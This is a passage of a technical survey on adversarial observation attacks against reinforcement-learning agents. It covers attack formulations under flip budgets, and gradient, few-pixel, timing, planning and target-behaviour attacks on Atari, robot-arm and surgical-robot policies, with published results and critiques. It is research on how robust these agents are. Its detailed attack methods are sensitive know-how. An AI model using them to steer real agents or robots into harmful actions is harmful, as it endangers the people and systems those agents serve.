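A pooled flip budget, like other limits on a long-run average, makes the attacker's problem a constrained Markov decision process. *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta, 2020) describes the standard solution for episodes of fixed length. The unknowns are visit frequencies rather than the decision rule, and the objective and the limited quantity are both linear in those frequencies.

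For the attacker, let $q_t(s,\tilde s)$ be the probability that the true state at step $t$ is $s$ and the attacker shows $\tilde s$. Let $C(s,\tilde s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid \tilde s)\, c(s,a)$ be the expected cost to the agent, and $F(s,\tilde s)$ the probability that this observation flips the action. With a budget of $B$ expected flips, the attacker solves

$$\max_{q \ge 0} \; \sum_{t,s,\tilde s} q_t(s,\tilde s)\, C(s,\tilde s) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{t,s,\tilde s} q_t(s,\tilde s)\, F(s,\tilde s) \le B,$$

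$$\sum_{\tilde s} q_1(s,\tilde s) = \mu(s), \qquad \sum_{\tilde s} q_t(s',\tilde s) = \sum_{s,\tilde s} q_{t-1}(s,\tilde s)\, \tilde P(s' \mid s,\tilde s) \;\; \text{for } t > 1.$$

Here $\mu$ is the distribution of starting states and $\tilde P$ gives the transitions under attack. The equations in the second line require the probability of being in a state to match the probability of starting there or arriving there from the previous step. They are what a ranking of separate states leaves out. Once the attacker has solved the program, it shows $\tilde s$ in state $s$ with probability

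$$\nu_t(\tilde s \mid s) = \frac{q_t(s,\tilde s)}{\sum_{\tilde s'} q_t(s,\tilde s')}.$$

For the junction, let $x$, $y$ and $z$ be the expected numbers of flips at the junction, on the cliff path and in the valley. The program reduces to

$$\max \; x + 100y + 10z \quad \text{subject to} \quad x+y+z \le 1, \quad 0 \le y \le x \le 1, \quad 0 \le z \le 2(1-x).$$

The condition $y \le x$ holds because the attacker can cause a flip on the cliff path only after sending the walker there. The solution is $x = y = 0.5$ and $z = 0$. Dividing flips by visits gives a flip probability of 0.5 at the junction and $0.5/0.5 = 1$ on the cliff path.

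The usual method of working backwards from the last step fails here, as *A Sample-Efficient Algorithm for Episodic Finite-Horizon MDP with Constraints* (2020) points out. The best attack at the junction also has to be random, because an attacker who never randomises can either use two flips in every episode, which breaks the budget, or stay within the budget and cause a cost of only 10.

The attacker needs little randomness. *Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage* (2026) proves for long-run averages that the best policy needs to mix at most one more deterministic policy than there are binding constraints. With a single flip budget, that is at most two policies. The junction attack has this form. The attacker could toss a coin before each episode and either cause both flips or do nothing, so half the episodes would look normal.

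If later rewards are discounted, the same approach works with discounted visits. *Achieving Instance-dependent Sample Complexity for Constrained Markov Decision Process* (2024) defines the frequency of a state and action as the expected discounted time spent on them, multiplied by $1-\gamma$. The frequencies then add up to 1, and the budget becomes a limit $\beta$ on the discounted average flip probability. Discounting makes early flips use more of this budget than late ones, and it also gives early losses more weight.

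### Mixtures, prices and larger problems

For a sampled policy, the program above can overcharge the attacker. It adds up the flip probabilities of the individual observations, although their effects can partly cancel out in a mixture. To charge for the mixture instead, we can introduce a variable $u_t(s,a) \ge 0$ for the probability that each action gains, and replace the budget constraint with

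$$u_t(s,a) \ge \sum_{\tilde s} q_t(s,\tilde s)\big(\pi(a \mid \tilde s) - \pi(a \mid s)\big), \qquad \sum_{t,s,a} u_t(s,a) \le B.$$

The gains in each state add up to the total variation distance multiplied by the probability of visiting that state, so their sum over all states is the expected number of flips. The problem is still a linear program, but it has more constraints, and the limit of two deterministic policies no longer follows directly.

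Another way to solve the constrained problem is to replace the shared budget with a penalty of $\lambda$ per expected flip. The attacker then maximises the agent's loss minus the total penalty. Without a shared budget, working backwards is possible again. In the ten-decision example, any $\lambda$ between 1 and 100 makes the attacker flip only the tenth decision, which uses the budget exactly. At the junction, causing both flips gives the attacker $101 - 2\lambda$, so it does this in every episode if $\lambda$ is below 50.5 and never if it is above. At exactly 50.5, both choices are equally good, so any mix is optimal and $\lambda$ doesn't determine the proportions.

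The same jump appears in *Balancing detectability and performance of attacks on the control channel*, which also tests a deterministic attack trained with a penalty on detectability. In an inventory-control problem, the attack's detectability was either about 0.56 or zero, depending on the penalty weight.

Lagrange multipliers are still useful when the linear program is too large to solve. Efroni and colleagues describe methods that alternate between improving the policy at the current multiplier and adjusting the multiplier, raising it when the policy exceeds the budget and lowering it when the policy is under budget. The guarantees for these methods are weaker than for the linear program because they bound only the net excess over the budget during learning, so an attacker who learned this way could go far over its flip budget in some episodes and make up for it in others.

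The size of the program depends on how many false observations the attacker considers. With 1,000 states, ten steps and every state available as a false observation, the program has ten million unknowns. Most of them are redundant against a greedy agent, because all observations that lead to the same action have the same effect. The attacker needs only one observation for each action it can induce, so with four actions the program needs at most 40,000 unknowns. Sun and colleagues use the same idea for Atari games, where an observation is an image but there are at most 18 actions. Their attacker first decides how to change the action and then searches for an image that produces that change.

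## Attack experiments with state-neutral objectives

In these experiments the attacker tries to change the agent's action, with no measure of which changes do harm. The experimenters limit how far an observation may move or how many pixels may change, and the flip probability results from that limit. Unlike the SHIFT experiments on Freeway, none of these studies published a flip rate. Most published only the lost reward, so we have to look for other figures that might let us infer one.

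### Gradient-sign attacks on Atari agents

Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, took the fast gradient sign method from image classification and applied it to trained agents. An attack on a classifier makes the correct label less likely. A game frame has no correct label, so they assumed that the agent plays well and treated its most probable action $a^*(s)$ as correct. The attacker then increases the cross-entropy loss

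$$-\log \pi(a^*(s) \mid \tilde s),$$

which is the same as making that action less probable. If the agent was about to make a mistake, the attack may correct it.

The experiments used agents trained with DQN, TRPO and A3C on Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. Each agent sees the last four frames at 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 brightness values between 0 and 1. DQN agents act greedily, and a greedy choice has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so the attacker first converts their action values into probabilities. The DQN agents still act greedily.

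With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the attack often cut the agent's score by half or more. A change of 0.001 is about a quarter of one brightness step in an ordinary 8-bit image, so saving the altered frame in that format would erase the attack. An attacker would need access to the numbers inside the agent's software. Attacks under the $\ell_1$ norm did the most damage. There, the same $\varepsilon$ allows a total change of about 28, enough to turn 28 values from black to white. In one Pong frame, the attack drew a fake ball below the real one and the agent missed.

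DQN agents were more vulnerable than the others. Attacks computed on a different network trained for the same game also worked, though less well. In most games, they still worked when that network was trained with a different algorithm.

Huang and colleagues plotted average scores over ten episodes for each $\varepsilon$ but did not count flips. These curves don't determine the flip rate, because a halved score could come from a few flips at critical moments or from flips in nearly every frame.

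### A few pixels on a few frames

Qu, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Minimalistic Attacks*, asked how little an attacker needs to change. Their attacker doesn't see the network and can only query it for action probabilities. It changes between one and ten pixels, and only on selected frames. On each of those frames it maximises

$$\max_{a \neq a^*(s)} \pi(a \mid \tilde s) - \pi(a^*(s) \mid \tilde s),$$

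which is positive only if the greedy action has changed. They chose this over a distance between action distributions because such a distance can grow without causing a flip, as with observation B at the cliff. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines and randomly alters its best candidates, evaluates up to 400 alterations and stops at the first flip. Whatever action the agent has flipped to, the attacker accepts it.

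The experiments covered agents trained by four algorithms on six Atari games. On most games, changing four pixels was enough to ruin the agent's play almost completely. In Breakout, changing a single pixel more than halved each of the four agents' scores, and in Qbert, changing two pixels reduced the DQN agent's score from 10,000 to 0. The attacker could sometimes reuse the pixels that had worked on the previous attacked frame instead of searching again.

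The attacker selects frames where the entropy of the action probabilities is low, meaning the agent strongly prefers one action. In Pong, these are the frames where the ball is close to the paddle. The choice of altered pixels is state-neutral, but the timing is not, since the attacker favours moments when a mistake is likely to reduce the agent's reward.

The timing matters a great deal. Changing one pixel on an average of six frames per episode cut the Breakout DQN agent's score from 224 to 13.7. An attack can directly flip an action only on an attacked frame, so there were at most about six such flips per episode. Qu and colleagues give an average episode length of 535 frames, which puts the flip rate at 1.1% or less. Attacks also shorten episodes, so the number of flips is more reliable than the percentage. A Breakout player has five lives and loses one for each missed ball, which explains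 how about six flips can ruin a game. The PPO agent's score also fell sharply, but with 27 attacked frames.

They justify leaving reward out of the objective by citing Bellman's principle of optimality, arguing that a changed action must reduce the total reward. This is only true if the original action was optimal and no other action was equally good. Even then, we can't infer from the principle how much reward a flip loses.

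### The maximal action difference attack

For agents with continuous actions, Zhang and colleagues introduced the maximal action difference (MAD) attack. It searches the $\ell_\infty$ ball around the true state for the observation that maximises the KL divergence between the clean and attacked action distributions. If the agent draws its action from a normal distribution with mean $\mu(s)$ and a fixed covariance matrix $\Sigma$, this amounts to maximising

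$$m^2 = \big(\mu(\tilde s) - \mu(s)\big)^\top \Sigma^{-1} \big(\mu(\tilde s) - \mu(s)\big).$$

Here $m$ is the shift in the mean action, measured in units of the agent's own noise. Both $m$ and the gradient are zero at the true state, so the search adds random noise to move away from it.

The attack's motivation is a theorem that the lost reward is at most a constant times the largest total variation distance the attacker can cause. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards between 0 and 1, the constant is 19,802. Since no loss can exceed 100, the theorem is informative only for flip probabilities below about 0.5%. It also gives only an upper bound, so large changes in the action probabilities don't guarantee a large loss.

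Average scores over 50 episodes for undefended PPO agents on three simulated robots show the difference. The last column is for Robust Sarsa, an attack that searches the same ball but uses learned action values to look for harmful actions.

| Robot | Distance budget | No attack | Random noise | MAD | Robust Sarsa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,168 | 2,915 | 1,505 | 779 |
| Walker2d | 0.05 | 4,620 | 4,480 | 4,469 | 914 |
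| Humanoid | 0.075 | 5,271 | 5,648 | 1,140 | 1,036 |

On Humanoid, MAD did almost as much harm as the attack that uses action values. On Walker2d, it did no more harm than random noise, although the same ball contained observations that reduced the agent's reward by 80%. An experimenter who tried only MAD would have thought the Walker2d agent was robust.

Zhang and colleagues did not measure a flip rate here, but they could easily have done so. With fixed noise, the flip probability is $2\Phi(m/2) - 1$, and the attack already computes $m$. Maximising the KL divergence therefore also maximises the flip probability, which is not generally true for discrete actions. The published rewards are not enough to recover $m$, but others could measure it because the code and trained agents are public.

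The same paper has Atari results from an untargeted gradient attack with a budget of 1/255 per pixel. The undefended DQN agent's score fell from 21 to −21 (the lowest possible score) in Pong, from 34 to 0 in Freeway, and from 1,308 to 56 in BankHeist. The paper also gives an action certification rate, the share of actions proven not to change under any perturbation within the budget. One minus this rate is an upper limit on the flip rate.

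The undefended agents have a certification rate of zero, so their flip rate could be anything up to 100%. For the best-certified defended agents, the upper limit on the flip rate is zero in Pong and Freeway, 1.6% in BankHeist and 52.5% in RoadRunner. The RoadRunner agent lost no reward under attack, so either its real flip rate was much lower than 52.5% or the flips were harmless.

*Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Learned Telesurgery Policies* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests a similar objective on a physical surgical robot. The policies had learned by imitating a human operator, without reinforcement learning. The "disruptive" attack alters the camera image to maximise the squared distance between the policy's actions on the clean and altered images. On a task that involves removing foam from artificial tissue, three policies succeeded in 9, 9 and 7 of 10 trials without an attack, and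 in 9, 8 and 6 with random noise. With an attack optimised for each image, they never succeeded.

Jin and colleagues report how much the action changes only for attacks that aim at a chosen direction, so their results for disruptive attacks can't be related to the size of the change. *BadWAM* (2026), a study of attacks on robot models that predict both actions and future images, reports task success and the average distance between clean and attacked actions. That distance is the closest equivalent of a flip rate for continuous actions when the noise level is unknown.

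### Shifting the whole action distribution

Some earlier attacks on continuous policies draw one action for the true state and one for the altered observation, then try to move them apart. Much of the difference between two such draws is just the policy's own noise. Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Adversarial Attacks in Reinforcement Learning from Policy Distribution Perspective*, instead compare the full distributions. Their attack, DAPGD, maximises the Bhattacharyya distance

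$$D_B = -\ln \int \sqrt{\pi(a \mid \tilde s)\,\pi(a \mid s)}\; da,$$

which is zero if the two distributions are identical and grows as they overlap less. The attacker takes 50 or 100 small gradient-sign steps and may move each coordinate of the observation by at most 0.1.

The agents, trained with TRPO, drive a simulated car that has to reach a goal, follow a circle or press buttons. The table gives the average reward over 1,000 episodes, using the more damaging of the two step counts for each attack. PGD compares sampled actions. TPGD was the strongest earlier attack overall.

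| Task | No attack | PGD | TPGD | DAPGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 26.0 | 23.0 | 20.3 | 20.0 |
| Circle | 42.1 | 40.9 | 33.8 | 33.4 |
| Button | 9.1 | 7.0 | 6.5 | 5.4 |

Duan and colleagues report that DAPGD reduced reward by an average of 18.67% more than the best earlier attack. Most of this average comes from Button, where the reduction was 45% larger, compared with about 6% on Goal and 5% on Circle. TPGD was designed to increase the KL divergence between a classifier's clean and attacked outputs, so it may already have had most of the advantage of comparing distributions.

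They also found that the Bhattacharyya distance worked better than KL divergence on Button. This is surprising because, for normal distributions with the same fixed noise, the Bhattacharyya distance is $m^2/8$ and the KL divergence is $m^2/2$, so an attack that uses only the sign of the gradient would take the same steps with either. The noise in their policies may have depended on the observation, or the difference may be due to chance or implementation details.

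They measured only reward. If they had published the average $D_B$ as well, it would at least have narrowed down the flip probability, since

$$1 - e^{-D_B} \le D_{TV} \le \sqrt{1 - e^{-2D_B}}.$$

A distance of 0.1, for example, means a flip probability between 10% and 43%, or about 35% for normal distributions with equal noise. The car should also avoid hazards in these tasks, but the results don't include how often it hit them, so we can't tell whether the altered driving was dangerous or merely slow.

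### Path finding with several robots

Ahmed (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks*, returned to discrete actions and an objective almost identical to the one from 2017. Four robots on an 8 by 8 grid share one policy. Each sees a 5 by 5 window with obstacles, other robots and a hint towards its goal, and can wait or move in four directions. The attacker alters every robot's observation at every step so that the policy no longer prefers the action it would choose without the attack. One wrong step can block another robot, so a flip may mostly harm a robot whose own action did not change.

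Without an attack, 95.8% of the robots reached their goals in time. Ahmed tested 21 kinds of disturbance, ten of them gradient attacks and the rest plain noise or missing data. Average success was 73.3%. The lowest was 2.5%, which Ahmed attributes to a single gradient-sign step with $\varepsilon = 0.20$.

But PGD, which takes ten smaller steps and usually maximises its objective better, left success at 72.5% with the same budget and at 42.5% with a budget of 0.30. These figures are the lowest from five random starts. If the attribution is right, the cruder attack did far more harm. It may have caused more action flips or worse ones, and we would need the flip rates to know which.

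One of the paper's figures marks the action flips at a single step of one episode under six kinds of disturbance. Under the gradient attacks, the undefended policy has more flips than a defended one. The paper does not report a flip rate over whole episodes, but one could be computed from the available code and test seeds.

Ahmed also certifies action stability using randomised smoothing with $\sigma = 0.10$. If $p_A$ is the probability of the most frequent action under this noise, that action can't lose its lead when the observation moves by a Euclidean distance of less than

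$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A).$$

The average radius for the undefended policy was 0.088. An attack that changes all 75 inputs by 0.20 has a length of 1.73, about twenty times the radius, so the certificate doesn't cover the attacks in the experiment. The certificate also applies only to a policy that takes a vote over noisy copies of its observation, which the robots don't do. Voting would have reduced their success rate without an attack to about 65%.

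An action can be stable without being good. The training method with the largest average radius, 0.207, produced a policy that succeeded only 57.5% of the time when it was not under attack.

### What lies across the decision boundary

Some of the altered observations in these studies contain invisible noise, one has a second ball, and others have a single changed pixel or a faint wall that isn't there. In each case, the attacker looks for a nearby decision boundary, where the policy's preferred action changes, and tries to push the observation across it, regardless of which action is on the other side.

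The gradient of the cross-entropy loss shows which way the attacker goes. If $z_a(s)$ is the network's score for action $a$ before it converts the scores into probabilities, the gradient at the true state is

$$\sum_{a \neq a^*} \pi(a \mid s)\,\big(\nabla z_a(s) - \nabla z_{a^*}(s)\big).$$

Each alternative action pulls the attack in its own direction, weighted by the action's current probability. If a cliff walker goes forward, left or right with probabilities 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01, the pull towards left has four times the weight of the pull towards right. The attack therefore tends to push the agent towards its second choice, which for a well-trained agent may be nearly as good as the first. The slopes of the action scores also matter, so the attack can still make the agent step over the edge if the decision boundary for that action is closer.

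Continuous policies have no such boundaries, so the attacker looks for the direction in which the action changes fastest. A test attack by Schott and colleagues makes the indifference explicit by picking a random action near the clean one and altering the observation to move the agent's action closer to it.

These experiments can show how easily an agent's decisions change, especially if the experimenter counts flips, but not how bad the changes could be. A large loss proves that some changes were harmful, but a small loss may only mean that the attacker happened to cause harmless ones.

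*Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Jiang and Kong, 2026) used MAD as a baseline on a simulated object-handling task with six agents, three of them under attack, and a distance budget of 0.06. The safety cost measures how badly the team breaks its safety rules.

| Training method | Safety cost, no attack | Random noise | MAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACPO | 66.1 | 128.8 | 97.6 |
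| MAPPO-Lag | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| WCMASAC | 7.2 | 8.1 | 16.2 |
| HASAC-Lag | 26.9 | 46.9 | 39.7 |

For two of the four methods, random noise led to a higher average cost than MAD, the attack designed to change actions as much as possible, although costs varied widely between episodes. An attack aimed at the safety cost raised the MAPPO-Lag team's cost to 21.4 with the same distance budget, even though the team looks perfectly safe in this table and MAD hardly affected its reward.

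## Attack experiments with targeted objectives

A targeted attacker has to work out more than a neutral one: which action it wants, when that action would matter, and which observation would produce it. In the experiments below, all in simulation, attackers choose when to attack, try to minimize the agent's return, lead the agent to a chosen state, or make it do a different task.

### Attacking a quarter of the steps

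The first gradient attacks on game-playing agents altered every frame. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, asked how many of those alterations the attacker really needs. Their ideal attacker may alter at most $\Gamma$ observations in an episode and solves

$$\min_{b,\,\delta} \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \tilde s_t = s_t + b_t \delta_t, \quad b_t \in \{0,1\}, \quad \sum_t b_t \le \Gamma,$$

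where $\delta_t$ is the perturbation and $b_t = 1$ means that the attacker uses it at step $t$. An episode of $L$ steps has $2^L$ possible schedules, and each attack can change everything the agent sees afterwards, so they settle for a shortcut. The attacker acts only when the agent strongly prefers one action to another, which they measure by

$$c(s) = \max_a \pi(a \mid s) - \min_a \pi(a \mid s).$$

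For DQN agents, $\pi$ stands for the action values converted into probabilities with a softmax function. Whenever $c(s)$ reaches a threshold, the attacker looks for a small alteration that turns the agent's least preferred action into its most preferred one. (The paper calls this threshold $\beta$, but it has nothing to do with a flip-probability budget.)

A plot of $c$ over part of a Pong game illustrates the idea. At step 25 the ball is far from the paddle, $c$ is low, and an attack has no effect on the reward. At step 84 the agent must move up to hit the ball, but an equally small alteration makes it move down and miss.

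The attack was tested on DQN and A3C agents in five Atari games. On average, attacking 25% of the steps reduced the score as much as attacking all of them. This is the closest published test of a pooled budget, although it limits attacked steps rather than flips. If every attempt succeeded, a quarter of the agent's actions changed, but the flip rate may have been lower because failed attempts also count towards the limit.

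It's hard to say how much of this success came from good timing, because the paper doesn't compare the attack with one that picks a quarter of the steps at random. A Pong agent that already loses every point also can't score any lower, so most of the changes may add nothing when an attacker alters every frame. The average of 25% is also high compared with the six frames per game that Qu and colleagues altered to ruin a Breakout agent, using a similar timing rule.

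The rule measures the agent's confidence, which is only a rough guide to how much harm a flip would do. If two routes are equally good and training happened to settle on one of them, the agent may choose it with near certainty, even though a flip does no harm. The rule works better for DQN agents, because the softmax starts from action values. With two actions whose values differ by $g$, it gives $c = \tanh(g/2)$, which is 0.05 for a difference of 0.1 and 0.91 for a difference of 3. For these agents, the attacker ranks moments by the harm of the worst flip, which works when the decisions are separate but not when one flip makes a later one more harmful.

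### Choosing the action first and the image second

An attacker who wants the lowest possible return could in principle learn by trial and error which false observation to show in each state, as an earlier attack, SA-RL, does. In Atari games, SA-RL has to learn to produce whole images.

The attack by Sun and colleagues, PA-AD, divides the work between two components. A "director" decides how the agent's behaviour should change, and an "actor" searches for an observation that changes it that way. If the agent acts greedily, the director simply names an action. If the agent samples its actions, the director names a direction $d$ in the space of action probabilities, such as "less forward, more right". The actor then looks within the distance budget for the observation $\tilde s$ that maximises

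$$\|\pi(\cdot \mid \tilde s) - \pi(\cdot \mid s)\| + \lambda \cos\big(\pi(\cdot \mid \tilde s) - \pi(\cdot \mid s),\, d\big).$$

The first term rewards a large change, and the second rewards a change in the requested direction. The agent acts on the altered observation, and the director receives the negative of the agent's reward. Over many episodes, the director learns which requests lower the agent's long-term reward. Values of the weight $\lambda$ from 0.2 to 5 gave similar results.

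The actor always shifts the agent's action probabilities as far as it can, and a theorem justifies this. If the agent's behaviour stays fixed in every state except one, and its action probabilities in that state move along a straight line away from the normal ones, the agent's value either rises throughout, falls throughout or stays the same. So if a small shift in some direction helps the attacker, a larger shift in that direction helps at least as much, and the search only needs to consider the furthest reachable points.

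The same argument applies to a per-step flip budget, so an attacker that has chosen a harmful direction should use all of the permitted flip probability. This does not follow for a pooled budget.

Because the task is split, the director has much less to learn than the adversary in SA-RL. However, the actor needs access to the agent's network, which SA-RL does not require.

### Planning ahead and looking one step ahead

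Sun and colleagues compared PA-AD with simpler attacks at equal distance budgets. The table gives average scores for undefended DQN agents over 1,000 episodes. MinBest and MaxDiff (another name for MAD) are state-neutral; MinBest makes the agent's preferred action less likely. MinQ targets the action with the lowest value at the current step, while PA-AD plans over the episode.

| Game | No attack | MinBest | MaxDiff | MinQ | PA-AD |
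|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 96 | 53 | 95 | 88 | 19 |
| Pong | 21 | −10 | 15 | 14 | −21 |
| RoadRunner | 46,278 | 17,012 | 36,074 | 5,765 | 0 |
| Freeway | 34 | 12 | 22 | 15 | 9 |
| Seaquest | 10,650 | 3,820 | 5,718 | 6,468 | 2,304 |
| Alien | 1,623 | 819 | 869 | 938 | 256 |
| Tutankham | 227 | 30 | 130 | 88 | 0 |

PA-AD did the most damage in every game, as expected. Surprisingly, MinQ did less damage than MinBest in six of the seven games, even though it is the only one-step attack in the table that takes harm into account.

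A likely explanation is that MinQ's goal is too hard to achieve within these distance budgets, which are only 0.0002 to 0.001 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. MinBest succeeds if the agent takes any action other than its original one, while MinQ needs one particular action, which may be out of reach. MinQ may therefore have caused fewer flips, though nobody counted them. PA-AD avoids this problem because its director learns from what the agent actually does. If the actor can't produce the action the director requests, the director gets no extra reward for that request and learns to request a different action.

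A better search method can also close much of the gap. MinBest with momentum, which carries part of each search step over to the next, lowered the Seaquest score to 2,337, about the same as PA-AD. It uses no planning or knowledge of rewards.

The ranking of attacks is more consistent for simulated robots. The scores are averages over 50 episodes for undefended PPO agents. Robust Sarsa looks only one step ahead, while SA-RL and PA-AD plan further ahead.

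| Robot | No attack | Random noise | MAD | Robust Sarsa | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,167 | 2,101 | 1,410 | 794 | 636 | 160 |
| Walker2d | 4,472 | 3,007 | 2,869 | 1,336 | 1,086 | 804 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,117 | 5,486 | 1,836 | 489 | −660 | −356 |
| Ant | 5,687 | 5,261 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 | −2,580 |

On Walker2d, MAD again did hardly more harm than random noise. On Ant, the planning attackers pushed the score far below zero, but the neutral and one-step attacks did not. Part of PA-AD's lead comes from training many attackers, since its scores are for the strongest of 50, while Robust Sarsa's are for the best of 30 runs. Reporting the strongest result is a sensible way to look for an agent's worst case, but it makes the comparison with MAD, which needs no training, somewhat uneven.

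Planning helps the attacker when a flip that does little harm leads to one that does more, as at the junction, but the attacker first has to find such a sequence. In MountainCar, a task where a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill, the lowest possible score is −200. After the same amount of training, PA-AD lowered the score to −199.45 and SA-RL only to −128. In CartPole, which is easier to explore, both attacks were equally strong.

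Training an attacker can also fail without any obvious sign. Of 216 training configurations tried on Walker2d, only one produced an SA-RL attacker that reduced the average score below 2,000, and most left it between 4,000 and 4,500. About a fifth of the configurations worked for PA-AD. Someone who trained a single SA-RL attacker with ordinary settings would probably have concluded that the robot was safe from attack.

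### Leading the agent to a chosen state

An attacker may have a goal other than lowering the agent's reward. Lin and colleagues' second attack, which they call the enchanting attack, is designed to bring the agent to a particular state after $H$ steps. As an example of the danger, they describe an attacker steering a self-driving car into a chosen obstacle.

The attacker first plans a sequence of actions as if it controlled the agent completely. To predict where actions lead, it trains a neural network to predict future video frames. It samples 2,000 action sequences, keeps the 400 whose predicted final frames are closest to the target, and draws new sequences that resemble those. It repeats this for several rounds to produce a plan, then alters the current observation to make the agent take the plan's first action. After the game advances, the attacker plans again from the new state, so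 a failed attempt doesn't ruin the rest of the attack.

The tests used target states recorded after running the game under random actions for $H$ steps. Each attack then began from the same starting point and succeeded if the final image was close enough to the recorded one. For targets fewer than 40 steps away, the success rate was above 70% in three of the five games. It was lower in Seaquest and ChopperCommand, where enemies appear at random and the video predictions were less accurate.

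These rates may overstate the attack's success, because screens of the same game a second apart often look alike and the paper doesn't report how often an unattacked agent would have counted as reaching the target. A target reached by random play is also rarely a state an attacker would care about. The attack did worst in the games that are hardest to predict, which suggests that its weak point is the forecast.

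Unlike in the reward-minimising attacks, no single flip in this attack has to do harm. A flip's value depends on the rest of the plan, and the attacker can leave the action alone where the agent would have followed the plan anyway.

### Imposing a behaviour

Hussenot, Geist and Pietquin went further and had the agent imitate an opponent's policy in every state it visits. The attacker must already have such a policy, and Bai, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue in *RAT* that a suitable one is often hard to provide and that a reward is a poor substitute. In their example, a robot collects coins. An attacker who minimises the robot's reward keeps it away from the coins, but an attacker who wants it to run into a bomb needs an objective that includes the bomb.

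RAT learns the target behaviour from comparisons. A judge sees two short clips of behaviour and says which is closer to what the attacker wants. A reward model learns to predict these choices, so that a clip whose total predicted reward is higher by 1 should win about 73% of the time. Ordinary reinforcement learning then turns the reward model into a target policy $\pi^\dagger$. At the same time, the adversary learns to bring the attacked agent's action probabilities close to those of the target policy:

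$$\min_\nu \; \mathbb{E}_s\Big[h(s)\, D_{KL}\big(\pi_\nu(\cdot \mid s) \,\|\, \pi^\dagger(\cdot \mid s)\big)\Big].$$

The weight $h(s)$ is itself learned, and makes some states count for more in the adversary's training.

The victims were simulated robot arms, each trained for one task, such as opening a window. In one set of tests, the attacker tried to make the arm move an object to a place far from the intended one. In the other, the attacker tried to make the arm do the opposite of its task, such as closing the window. The attacker could change each coordinate of the observation by at most 0.1. The table gives success rates averaged over eight tasks in each set. SA-RL and PA-AD normally minimise the agent's reward, but here they were applied to the attacker's goal, using either the learned reward or the true reward for the target behaviour.

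| Attack | Object moved elsewhere | Opposite task |
|---|---|---|
| RAT | 84.7% | 91.1% |
| SA-RL, true reward | 63.0% | 23.6% |
| SA-RL, learned reward | 13.3% | 13.6% |
| PA-AD, true reward | 0.8% | 22.8% |
| PA-AD, learned reward | 0.8% | 25.9% |
| Random noise | 0% | 1.0% |

PA-AD, the strongest attack on most of the simulated robots above, almost never caused an object to end up in the wrong place. Bai and colleagues attribute this to a lack of useful training data. An arm that has only learned to open a window spends little time in states where windows get closed, so the attacker rarely encounters examples of its goal to learn from. RAT avoids this by letting the attacked agent act for the first part of an episode and the target policy for the rest. Without this switch between policies, RAT's success rate at moving an object elsewhere in the drawer-closing task fell from 80.9% to 26.0%.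 Without the target policy, it fell to 8.0%.

Weighting the states mattered much less. Leaving the weighting out lowered the success rate by 1 to 11 percentage points in three tasks and raised it by 5 in the fourth. The paper's visualisations show higher learned weights for more successful trajectories. The weights therefore indicate which examples the adversary learned from, but give little information about where in an episode it altered the observations most.

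The experiments make the attack look easier than it would be in practice. The "judge" that compared clips was a program using the true reward rather than a person, and RAT needed up to 9,000 comparisons per task. If the observations give positions in metres, as the success measures do, the attacker could also misreport an object's position by 10 cm along each axis, when 5 cm was enough to decide success or failure in the tests of moving an object elsewhere.

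They also attacked two simulated walking robots controlled by a Decision Transformer, a model that learns from recorded behaviour and chooses actions based on a sequence of past observations. The attack made the HalfCheetah robot run backwards and the Walker robot balance on one foot. These results extend the attack to an agent with memory, but the paper illustrates them with pictures and gives no success rates.

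Random noise is the only attack in these tests that doesn't favour particular actions. It shows that arms don't close windows by accident. A neutral attacker such as MAD would have been a more useful baseline, because it would have shown how often large but undirected changes cause an arm to close the window.

### Alterations that concentrate and connect

A neutral attacker usually spreads its alterations over the whole observation and treats every step the same way. Targeted attacks can be more selective about what they alter and how each alteration relates to the next.

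*State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the first kind of selectivity with a simulated four-wheeled robot that must reach a goal while avoiding hazards. An attacker who spreads the alterations evenly over all the robot's readings makes it wander a little, but it still reaches the goal. An attacker who uses most of the same budget on the front readings makes it drive into hazards and miss the goal. This is a single example with a hand-picked direction, but it fits the paper's general argument that an agent can often make up for a changed action by choosing a different one later, so the biggest change in behaviour needn't cause the biggest loss.

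The STAR attack learns which readings to concentrate on. It changes each reading in the direction given by the gradient's sign, and a mask sets the size of each change. With a mask setting of 0.9, for example, the critical readings receive 90% of the maximum change and the others 10%. STAR also tries to push the agent into a wider range of states than it normally visits, because the agent may handle some of them badly.

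The theory behind STAR is less convincing. The paper derives a necessary and a sufficient condition for a successful attack, and both depend on the sum of the changes in probability over all actions. That sum is always zero, because any probability one action loses goes to others. The necessary condition therefore rules out no attacks. The sufficient condition can hold only if the attack leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged in the states that matter, which would not normally count as a successful attack.

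*Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* presents AAT, a transformer that generates each perturbation from the current state and the preceding states, perturbations and actions. It processes this history using several windows of different lengths. AAT learns from recordings of earlier attacks and gives more weight to perturbations that reduced later reward more than usual for that state.

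It is unclear whether an attacker gains anything from remembering its earlier perturbations. Remembering them doesn't help against a fixed agent without memory. It could help against Atari agents that see the last four frames together, because a frame altered on arrival stays in the agent's input for three more steps. It could also help an attacker whose total number of flips is capped, or one that wants the false images to be consistent with each other, as in SHIFT-I.

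The reported gain is modest, with AAT reducing reward by about 3% more than an existing reward-based attack. That attack also targets low reward, so the figure doesn't measure the advantage over a neutral adversary. Speed is a more practical benefit, since AAT produces each perturbation in a single pass through the network instead of searching at every step.

### More flips or worse flips

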